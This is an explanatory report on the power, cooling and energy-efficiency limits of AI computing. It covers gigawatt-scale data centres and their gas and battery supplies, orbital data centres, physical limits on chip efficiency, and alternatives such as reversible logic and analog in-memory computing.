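Part of the gain comes from running chips slower. Rubin's efficient setting lowers rack power from 227 kilowatts to about 189, so the example one-gigawatt site would hold about 278,000 accelerators. The site's total computing speed rises as long as each accelerator loses less than 17% of its speed, and Chu and colleagues' analysis suggests the loss is much smaller.

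NVIDIA's performance figure is harder to believe. The company expects the 40,000 accelerators to deliver up to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 4-bit training, or 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, which is exactly the datasheet peak. But the accelerators fit within 100 megawatts only because they run below their maximum power. Tom's Hardware also concluded that the figure was an estimate and that real workloads would probably achieve significantly less.

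Moving power between racks helps most when the racks are busy at different times. It therefore suits inference, where requests come and go, better than training, where racks tend to be busy at the same time.

### Power that swings

The accelerators in a training run all multiply matrices at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the whole cluster's power draw can jump and fall within milliseconds. An ordinary cloud data centre runs thousands of unrelated programs, whose power swings largely cancel out. SemiAnalysis reproduces a Google chart in which the load fluctuates by about 15 megawatts at an AI data centre, compared with 1.5 at a cloud one. Power drops for longer when a run stops to save its progress or a fault halts it.

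Generation and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. If a large load suddenly shuts off, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. If the change is big enough, protective equipment starts to disconnect generators or customers. Regular swings in demand can also make turbine shafts vibrate. A site with its own small power plant is more exposed than one on a large grid, because only a few machines absorb the disturbance.

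If the load of a one-gigawatt site fell by half for 10 milliseconds, the difference would be 5 million joules, or about 20 joules per accelerator, which capacitors in the rack's power supplies can absorb. If the same drop lasted 30 seconds, the difference would be about 4 megawatt-hours, which calls for batteries.

For those longer swings, how much power the batteries can deliver matters more than how much energy they store. A Tesla Megapack, a battery the size of a shipping container, stores nearly 4 megawatt-hours but delivers only 1 to 2 megawatts, so covering a 500-megawatt drop takes hundreds of them. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counts 720 in a satellite image from July 2026. At Colossus 2, a battery facility was in place by September 2025, before the gas turbines were fully connected.

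A cheaper remedy is to use software to limit how quickly the chips raise or lower their power, or to make them do useless arithmetic during pauses so that the load stays level. The second option protects the electricity supply but adds about 5% to the chips' energy use if they would otherwise drop to half power for a tenth of the time.

Very large training clusters have still been built, but these problems have added the cost of batteries and power controls, much as heat added the cost of liquid metal and cold plates.

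### The largest clusters in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in early November, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 had overtaken it by the end of the month. The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates after that change. An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of one H100.

| Site | Owner | Main user | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
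|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |

These figures are capacities, inferred partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The group expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the first two sites is uncertain. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium chips do fewer 8-bit operations per watt than the Blackwell chips at Abilene.

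Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm that SpaceX formed after acquiring Musk's company xAI in 2026. Builders began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, and the first 110,000 accelerators were running about eight months later. By April 2026 a second 110,000 had followed, and by June at least another 220,000. The site started with 121 chillers and later added large arrays of dry coolers.

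The local grid could not deliver enough electricity that quickly, so SpaceXAI put portable gas turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators had decided that such equipment could run for up to a year without air permits. By July 2026 there were 69 turbines with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued in April, calling the site an unpermitted power plant, and neighbours complain of constant noise.

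The company later connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's publicly owned power company, as the Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported on 30 November 2026. Musk had said a day earlier that the connection would add almost 1 gigawatt. Voltgrid News notes that TVA has not confirmed that figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. Until TVA confirms the figure, the turbines' capacity is a better guide to what the site can run.

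At Abilene, the developer Crusoe combined grid power with gas from the start. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that the first 200 megawatts came online in September 2025 through a direct connection to the Texas grid. Crusoe also built 360 megawatts of gas turbines alongside the site in 13 months, finishing in January 2026. The site has eight buildings, each with 50,000 Blackwell accelerators. In April, Epoch AI estimated that four were running on about 600 megawatts of total power, and the 824 megawatts of IT power in November is for all eight.

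OpenAI's Shackelford County campus will depend on gas alone. Thomas (2026), in the Cleanview newsletter, reports a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts. That is nearly 30% more than the 2 gigawatts the campus is expected to need, presumably because some engines will always be out of service and there is no grid to fall back on. Data centres in Texas now hold permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power.

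Generating electricity on site from gas is often expensive, but waiting for power usually costs a data centre more in lost revenue. An estimate by Cleanview, quoted by Gaffney, puts the annual revenue of an AI data centre at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt would earn about $1 billion a month, while its electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost less than $1 billion a year. A company in that position would pay a large premium to get power six months sooner. The limit is therefore mostly how fast it can get turbines, transformers and permits. Permits may be the least predictable of the three, as Texas stopped issuing them to data-centre gas plants for two months in 2026.

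### The 2024 forecast for 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an August 2024 forecast by Epoch AI, named power as one of the tightest limits on growing training runs fourfold every year. Single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts looked possible by 2030, enough to support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A network of sites across the United States might reach 2 to 45 gigawatts. According to the forecast, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible by the end of the decade.

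Colossus 2 and Abilene both now exceed 1 gigawatt in total power, reaching the low end of the campus range four years early. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold per year. Most of this growth came from using more power. From the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 today, computing capacity rose almost fifteenfold, while IT power rose about eightfold and computing capacity per megawatt less than doubled.

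If all of Colossus 2 were used for one training run lasting 100 days at 30% utilisation, it would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations, close to the forecast's figure of 10²⁸ for the smallest 2030 campus. Such a run will probably never happen, because three companies share the cluster.

The upper part of the forecast is still untested. If the present trend continues, a single site could perform 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days by late 2029. Even if computing per watt improves by 40% a year, as Epoch AI's earlier hardware data suggest, that site would need about 13 gigawatts of IT power. A 5-gigawatt campus in 2030 would perform about 7 × 10²⁸ operations in the same time.

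Currently planned sites are smaller than either. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028. The biggest site projected for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, about 30% below the trend. Builders may still announce others in time, since Colossus 2 had its first accelerators running eight months after land clearing began. That site, however, started with an existing building. The forecast appears to have put gigawatt sites too late, but its prediction that power would begin to limit single sites before 2030 looks roughly right.

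### Training across several sites

A company that can't get 5 gigawatts at one site may be able to get 1 gigawatt at each of five sites. Each site keeps a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange their changes to the weights, average them and continue training from the same averaged weights.

Distance between sites adds little delay, because light in a fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds, while a training step on a large model lasts several seconds. The amount of data is the bigger problem. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of changes at 16 bits fills 2 terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds to send over a link of 10 terabits per second. If the sites exchanged changes after every 10-second step and waited for each exchange to finish, they would spend about 14% of their time waiting.

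The sites can reduce the loss by sending changes while they compute or by exchanging them less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of processors takes hundreds of training steps on its own between exchanges. At 500 steps, the same link would be busy for 1.6 seconds about every 80 minutes. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective, and the size of this effect at the largest scale is uncertain.

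Companies already spread training across sites in some form. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network. By Epoch AI's estimates, the two Fairwater sites together had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, more than any single site at the time. Using several sites does not reduce the energy per operation, and the total supply of electricity still matters. But companies no longer need to deliver all of that electricity to one place, which makes the single-site limit much less important for training.

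### Data centres in orbit

Putting server clusters in space would avoid the need for grid connections and permits. In a suitable orbit, solar panels receive almost constant sunlight, at about 1,360 watts per square metre. Google announced a research project on the idea in November 2025, and the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 GPU that month.

Cooling is harder there than on the ground, although space is cold, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. All of it has to leave as infrared radiation. An ideal surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 320 K, or 47°C, that is 595 watts from each side of a panel. For 1 gigawatt, the radiator needs an area of

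10⁹ W ÷ (2 × 595 W/m²) ≈ 840,000 m²

or 0.84 square kilometres. Real surfaces radiate perhaps 90% as well. The radiator can avoid most sunlight by staying edge-on to the sun, but in a low orbit it also absorbs infrared from the Earth. With an allowance of 150 watts per square metre for that, the area grows to about 1.1 square kilometres.

Hot coolant helps even more in space than on the ground, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 350 K, the ideal radiator shrinks to 0.59 square kilometres. But the coolant would then enter the chips at around 77°C, and the temperature difference driving heat out of the chip would be less than half of what Rubin has today.

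Solar panels that convert 30% of sunlight would need about 2.5 square kilometres to supply the same gigawatt, more than twice the radiator's 1.1 square kilometres. The main difficulty is the radiator's mass. At 5 kilograms per square metre, it would weigh 5,500 tonnes and need 55 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. The International Space Station's main cooling system removes about 70 kilowatts, less than a third of the heat from one Rubin rack.

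A gigawatt would in practice be spread over many satellites, each with its own panels and radiator. Inference divides easily among them, but training would need very fast links between satellites flying close together. Failed accelerators would be hard to replace. All of this is physically possible, so the case for orbit depends on whether launches become cheap enough before companies run out of sites on the ground where they are allowed to burn gas.

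## How much more efficient conventional chips can become

Satellites and gas turbines supply more power but don't reduce the energy each operation uses. Present chips use far more energy per operation than the physical minimum, so the practical limit on efficiency is how far engineers can improve ordinary transistors and wires. The best-known estimate puts that limit at about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, with a wide margin of error.

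### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, with k and T as in the thermal voltage. At 300 K, or 27°C, this Landauer limit is

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the heat comes from. A partition divides the box, and the molecule represents a 0 on the left side and a 1 on the right. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on. One way is to remove the partition and push the molecule into the left half with a piston. Because the molecule keeps hitting the piston, halving the gas's volume at constant temperature takes work, at least kT ln 2. The gas ends up no hotter, so all of that work must have left the box as heat.

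The same minimum applies to any way of storing a bit. Before the erasure the bit could be in two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. Ordinary logic discards information constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

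Converting this to FLOP per joule requires a guess at how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, which would allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, over three million times Rubin's datasheet efficiency.

A working chip can't get that close, because heat causes errors. The chance that random thermal motion pushes a circuit into the wrong state falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that separates the two states. At the Landauer limit, that chance is one half. An H100 in which 10% of the transistors switch at each clock tick makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second. At 10 kT per switch, it would make hundreds of trillions of errors a second. At 60 kT, it would make about one every three months, but a cluster of a million such chips would still make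 one every eight seconds. At 100 kT, these errors practically disappear.

Ho and colleagues therefore expect reliable storage to need 10 to 100 times the minimum. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, estimate that exact logic needs at least about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is a thousandth of a femtojoule). They add that neural networks could use less because they tolerate some errors. In their simulations, one switch of a state-of-the-art nanosheet transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules. The transistor itself therefore uses about 100 times the energy that exact logic requires and more than 10,000 times the Landauer limit.

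### Koomey's law and its slowing

For half a century, engineers narrowed this gap at a steady rate. The American researcher Jonathan Koomey found that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s, an 83-fold gain per decade. This pattern is now called Koomey's law. After 2000, the doubling time lengthened to about 2.7 years, a 13-fold gain per decade, as the supply voltage stopped falling.

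Supercomputers did slightly better than that. In *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. The data covered 9,682 machines from thirty editions of the TOP500, a ranking of the fastest computers, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. Speed doubled faster, every 1.85 years, so the machines also drew more power.

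Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the efficiency of AI accelerators at 16 bits was rising by 40% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which means only 29% a year. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in about two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of whole systems rose by 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

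Progress at a fixed precision has been much slower lately. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency rose 23 to 57% in four years, or only 5 to 12% a year. Meta's MTIA chip had already reached 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in 2024, about the same as Rubin at its efficient setting.

Most of the recent improvement came from using fewer bits. Dally told a workshop in November 2024 that the efficiency of AI hardware had risen 1,250-fold since 2012, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). Growth of 40% a year over the same period would have produced a 57-fold gain. Dally attributed the improvement to the change from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers and to instructions that each do more work, rather than to smaller transistors. He considers both methods largely exhausted and expects the next gains to come from sparsity,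 or skipping the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI likewise sees little or no room below 4 bits. A forecast that extends the past trend therefore relies on a source of gains that has nearly run out.

### Adding up switches and wires

Ho and colleagues avoided trends and estimated the ceiling from the parts of a chip. Their model covers CMOS chips that do 4-bit arithmetic, and it adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

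energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of switches per FLOP. The model assumes that each switch also charges one wire, so N is also the number of wires. C is the wire capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length, and V is the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range because nobody knows how far it can fall.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Basis |
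|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03 aJ | 1 aJ | earlier estimates of the reliable minimum |
| Switches, and wires charged, per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier with varying overhead |
| Wire capacitance per millimetre | 20 fF | 200 fF | a tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | five times the distance between gates |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | circuit studies and the industry roadmap |

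The estimate of the number of switches starts from the 368-transistor multiplier, which Ho and colleagues trim to 300 transistors. If only 10% of them switch at a time, 30 switch. The upper value assumes ten times as much circuitry, all of it switching. Such overhead seems realistic, because the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per tick. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

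Ho and colleagues estimated from the H100's power that the average wire length per transistor is about 240 nanometres, five times the distance between gates in recent chips. They then applied the same ratio to smaller gates. They assumed a voltage of 1 volt and attributed all 700 watts to wires. Using a more realistic 0.7 volts would double the estimated length, but attributing only half the power to wires would halve it, so the two simplifications roughly cancel.

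Voltage matters most because the formula squares it. In theory, a CMOS gate can work at 36 millivolts, but its current when on would then be only about four times its current when off. Studies of real circuits found that energy per operation is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because circuits run more slowly below that and leak for longer during each operation. Other researchers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

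Ho and colleagues then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. They sampled on a logarithmic scale, so that N, for example, was as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. Because the quantities may depend on one another, they also correlated the draws, with a random strength and direction. They admit this step is crude, but leaving it out would have made the result look more certain than it is.

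The geometric mean estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five in each direction). The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so Ho and colleagues divided by 16 to get a comparable 16-bit figure of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Within one standard deviation, the remaining gain ranges from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

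Setting every quantity to the middle of its range would give 9.3 × 10¹⁵, twice the published result. The random draws give a lower figure because switches and wires seldom both use little energy in the same draw, and whichever uses more accounts for most of the total. An efficient chip would therefore need improvements in both switches and wires.

The paper contains a few slips. It gives the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but that is kT; the limit is kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The wire-length calculation lists the H100 as having 8 × 10¹¹ transistors instead of 8 × 10¹⁰. Neither slip changes the result, since the range for the energy per switch comes from other studies and the 240 nanometres follows from the correct transistor count. The printed limits for wires alone also use V where the formula has V². The simulation seems to use V² correctly, because with V it could not have produced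 a result above 3.6 × 10¹⁵.

Other researchers have used the estimate with varying care. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, multiplies it by 1% of the energy the Earth radiates to cap the world's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. The cap ranges from 8 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹ if the efficiency varies by two standard deviations and the energy supply varies too. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites Ho and colleagues and an older study for a CMOS floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. That is hundreds of times too high for a 4-bit operation in Ho and colleagues' model and about 30 times too high for a 16-bit one. Rubin's datasheet already implies only 51 to 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation.

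### How much depends on voltage

The central estimate assumes that voltage will start falling again. The middle of the voltage range is about 0.24 volts, roughly a third of today's level. That drop alone would cut the energy needed to charge a wire about eightfold.

The industry's own 2022 roadmap is far more cautious, projecting 0.6 volts, gates 38 nanometres apart and no change in wire capacitance by 2037. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the middle of the model's range, each operation would use about 4 femtojoules to charge the wires. That would cap efficiency at 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit FLOP per joule, only 12 to 16 times Rubin's, before counting the energy the transistors use.

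Some of that smaller gain may not need new transistors. The National Academies volume cites a 2022 research chip for 4-bit inference, co-designed by Dally, that reached up to 95.6 trillion operations per joule. The chip is from the same 5-nanometre generation as the H100, but its best figure is five to six times Rubin's. This comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because a research chip can leave out much of what a commercial GPU needs and its best figure comes from favourable conditions. But it suggests that designers could still remove a lot of overhead from GPUs.

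The formula also leaves out how slowly chips would run at the lowest voltages in the model. Because each tenfold change in current takes at least 60 millivolts, a transistor on a 0.1-volt supply passes at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues ignore leakage because they expect it to fall to less than a millionth of a billionth of an ampere per transistor in the best case. A current 46 times that leakage would take about a microsecond to charge even the shortest wire in the model, and the H100's clock ticks about 2,000 times in a microsecond. A chip with such low voltage and leakage would run so slowly that matching an H100 would take thousands of times as much silicon.

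### What fewer bits save

A multiplier works much like long multiplication. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16 such products, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 256. Each product needs its own gate, and the adders grow in about the same proportion, so the circuit's size and energy use rise with the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues therefore assume a sixteenfold saving in going from 16 bits to 4.

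Published speeds show a smaller saving. If a chip draws the same power at every precision, then running twice as fast at a lower precision means using half the energy per operation. The speeds for the original Blackwell come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, and the others come from NVIDIA. None of them includes operations skipped because a value is zero.

| Chip | Gain from 16 to 8 bits | Gain from 8 to 4 bits | Gain from 16 to 4 bits |
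|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Blackwell (B200) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Rubin | 4.4 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Square rule | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

Much of a chip's energy goes to moving numbers, and that energy is proportional to the number of bits, not its square. NVIDIA's 4-bit format makes data only about 3.5 times smaller than at 16 bits, rather than 4 times, because it attaches an 8-bit scaling factor to every 16 values to preserve accuracy. Chips also add up the products at higher precision, and those adders shrink little when the inputs have fewer bits.

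Rubin's larger ratio probably reflects a design choice more than physics. Its gain from 16 to 8 bits is larger than the square rule predicts, which suggests that NVIDIA gave Rubin relatively few circuits for 16-bit work. If so, the chip may draw less than its full power at 16 bits, which would make the true energy saving smaller than a factor of 8.8.

The square rule could still hold in an ideal chip where arithmetic dominates. But the figure of 207 depends on that rule, and a comparison at 4 bits doesn't need it. At 4 bits, the central estimate is 240 to 310 times Rubin's efficiency, depending on Rubin's power setting. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach that level around 2043, and at 29% a year, around 2048. At the recent 16-bit pace of 5 to 12% a year, it would take at least another half-century.

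### What the model leaves out

Memory is the largest omission. The model uses wire lengths from inside an arithmetic unit, so the result leaves out nearly all the energy of fetching data. Reading one 4-bit weight from HBM at 3.5 picojoules per bit takes 14 picojoules, enough for about 66,000 operations at the central estimate. If 100 users share that read, memory still uses 70 femtojoules per operation, more than 300 times the energy of the arithmetic. Bonding the memory to the processor, at 0.2 picojoules per bit, would reduce the memory energy to 4 femtojoules per operation, still about 19 times that of the arithmetic.

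In training, where 10,000 tokens might share each read, HBM would add only about 0.7 femtojoules per operation, but that would still more than triple the total. Most real AI work therefore cannot reach the central estimate unless memory improves by a similar factor, and memory would probably limit efficiency in inference.

Cooling and power conversion also lower the efficiency of a whole site, but much less. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate these overheads at a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Heat inside the chip matters even less. The model assumes 27°C, and the thermal energy kT is 24% higher at 100°C. Ho and colleagues also ignore the current that flows when both transistors of a pair conduct at once, which they expect to increase the energy used by at most 50%.

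Other omissions from the model raise the ceiling. A chip that skips zeros does more useful work per joule without reducing the energy each operation uses, and numbers of 2 or 3 bits would need smaller circuits than the model assumes, if AI models could work at that precision. Ho and colleagues also exclude hardware that computes with light or analogue signals, does arithmetic inside its memory, or recovers the energy stored in its wires. A United States Department of Energy roadmap aims for a 100-fold efficiency gain in microelectronics within ten years, or 58% a year. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that a better digital switch alone cannot achieve this gain, because each multiplication requires thousands of switching events as well as the wiring between them.

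For conventional chips, the omitted factors that would lower the efficiency limit seem more important than those that would raise it. A 10- to 20-fold gain over Rubin seems plausible with the transistors the industry already plans, if designers also cut overhead and memory traffic. A 200-fold gain would also need much lower voltages.

### The price of electricity as a floor

Ho and colleagues draw an economic conclusion from the ceiling. Nobody can sell computing for long at less than the cost of its electricity, so

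lowest price per FLOP = price per joule ÷ FLOP per joule

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules of electricity. That is enough for up to 7 × 10²⁰ 4-bit operations at Rubin's datasheet efficiency, and would be enough for 1.7 × 10²³ at the central estimate. Once efficiency stops rising, the number of operations per dollar of electricity can increase only if electricity gets cheaper, regardless of chip prices.

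The minimum cost of computing set by electricity is well below present prices because hardware costs far more than power. Ho and colleagues compare the $30,000 price of an H100 in August 2023 with the roughly $3,000 of electricity needed to run it at full power for five years. If energy efficiency had stopped improving at the H100's level, cheaper hardware could still have cut the total cost up to elevenfold, from $33,000 to $3,000. Electricity for cooling and the rest of the site would raise that minimum.

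Chip prices also include a large profit. Ho and colleagues note that the cost of powering a chip is becoming comparable to that of manufacturing it. Stronger competition among chip makers could therefore bring prices close to the floor long before efficiency reaches its limit.

Electricity is not yet a growing share of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI finds that the power drawn per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, because energy efficiency and computing per dollar improved at about the same rate. That may be changing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that computing per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, while its figures imply that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips grows by 29 to 40% a year. If both trends continued, electricity costs would double relative to hardware costs in 5 to 11 years. But the gains in computing per dollar were concentrated in the period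 when buyers switched to Blackwell, so three years of data are weak evidence for a lasting gap.

Ostrovsky shows in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the average American electricity price, adjusted for inflation, has stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000. Industrial customers pay less, but prices have had no lasting fall in two decades, so there is little reason to expect cheaper power to lower the cost floor.

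## Hardware designed to avoid these limits

The 200-fold limit that Ho and colleagues calculated applies only to chips that work like present ones, which, for example, discard the energy stored in their wires on every cycle and keep memory separate from arithmetic circuits. Engineers have built hardware with different designs. Some of it clearly saves energy in a small test circuit, but running a large AI model is a much harder test.

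### Recovering the energy in the wires

A conventional gate loses half of CV² when it charges a wire, because at first the full supply voltage lies across the transistor. Adiabatic logic raises the supply voltage gradually, so the wire's voltage keeps up and only a small difference drives the current. If the ramp lasts a time t, the charge CV flows at a steady current of CV/t. In a path with resistance R, the heat is the current squared times R times t:

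(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

The formula holds when the ramp time t is much longer than RC, the time the wire takes to respond. Doubling t halves the loss. When the voltage ramps down, the charge flows back into the supply.

Suppose RC is 10 picoseconds and each ramp lasts 1 nanosecond. Charging and discharging the wire then loses 2% of CV², compared with 100% in a conventional gate. The advantage is much smaller than fiftyfold in practice, because a conventional gate uses almost no energy while its value stays the same. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, points out that energy-recovery logic charges every node on every cycle, even if nothing has changed. If a tenth of a conventional chip's capacitance charges and discharges each tick, the average loss is 10% of CV², and the adiabatic version saves only a factor of five. The adiabatic version is also slow, because two ramps with a pause of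 equal length after each take 4 nanoseconds, about seven ticks of the H100's clock.

Slowing the ramps further eventually stops saving energy, because the transistors leak for longer during each operation. Thornton adds that most adiabatic designs carry every signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors.

The logic has to change too. To return a wire's charge to the supply, the circuit needs a path that depends on whether the wire holds a 1, but an ordinary gate may already have discarded the inputs needed to determine this. The charge's energy is then lost as heat, and the loss is a large part of CV², far more than the Landauer minimum. Reversible logic avoids this by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, which requires extra circuitry to hold intermediate results and then undo them.

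*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many worked as expected, but none became a commercial product. DeBenedictis mainly blames the inductors, the coils in the power supply that take energy back from the chip and return it on the next cycle. A reversible chip draws roughly as much power as its conventional counterpart and saves energy by returning it to the supply. If the supply loses 10% of that energy on each cycle, the total saving cannot exceed tenfold, however good the logic is. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which lose very little energy but have to be very cold, and calculates that a chip like NVIDIA's Blackwell would need hundreds of layers of them.

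The best recent result is from Ice River, a test chip by the London company Vaire Computing with an on-chip energy-recycling supply. In an August 2025 test, it used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy that turns into heat. The adder therefore recovered 1 − 1/1.41, or 29%, which agrees with the Science News figure.

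A factor of 1.41 equals about one year of progress in AI accelerators at 40% a year. Vaire made the chip with 22-nanometre technology, which is over a decade old. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, co-founder Hannah Earley says that the team deliberately kept the logic simple, with only adders and shift registers, and that a second chip will aim for competitive speed, power and area. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, the analyst Peddie calls the company's early silicon a proof of concept.

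This trade of speed for energy suits AI better than most software, because AI work divides easily among many slow chips. Two adiabatic chips running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed using half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) calls AI the most promising application of reversible computing for this reason, and adds that cooler chips could sit closer together.

Reversible logic makes economic sense only if chips are very cheap or the buyer cannot get more power at any reasonable price. At 2023 prices, an H100 costs about ten times as much as five years of its electricity, so replacing one with ten that run at a tenth of the speed would add $270,000 of hardware to save at most $2,700 of electricity.

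### Multiplying inside the memory

Analog in-memory computing does arithmetic in the memory that stores the weights, so the weights don't have to move. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs to the rows of the array as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is its voltage times its conductance, so it represents an input times a weight. The currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire. With 256 rows, each column does 256 multiplications and adds the results in one step. Some newer designs add up charge on small capacitors instead of current.

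The energy saving can be large because a few transfers of charge replace the thousands of switching events in a digital multiplication. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites an analog result equivalent to 128 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, compared with 5 trillion for digital multiply-and-add circuits. Both used 28-nanometre technology at 0.8 volts, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but the 26-fold difference is between arithmetic circuits, not complete AI systems.

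The rest of the computer is digital, so a converter has to turn each column's total into a number. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) reports that converters take up to 60% of the energy in state-of-the-art analog chips. Each extra bit of resolution halves the gap between neighbouring levels, so the random noise in the circuit must also halve. Once noise is the limit, halving it takes four times the energy, because the noise in a capacitor's voltage falls only with the square root of its capacitance.

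Taller columns let one conversion serve more multiplications, but they also require a more precise converter. The products in a column vary in sign and size, so they partly cancel. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) explain in *SMART-AIMC* that the typical total grows with the square root of the number of rows, while the range the converter has to cover grows in proportion to the number of rows. With four times as many rows, the signal fills half as much of the range, so the converter needs one more bit for the same accuracy. That bit quadruples the energy of each conversion, which cancels the gain from using it for four times as many multiplications.

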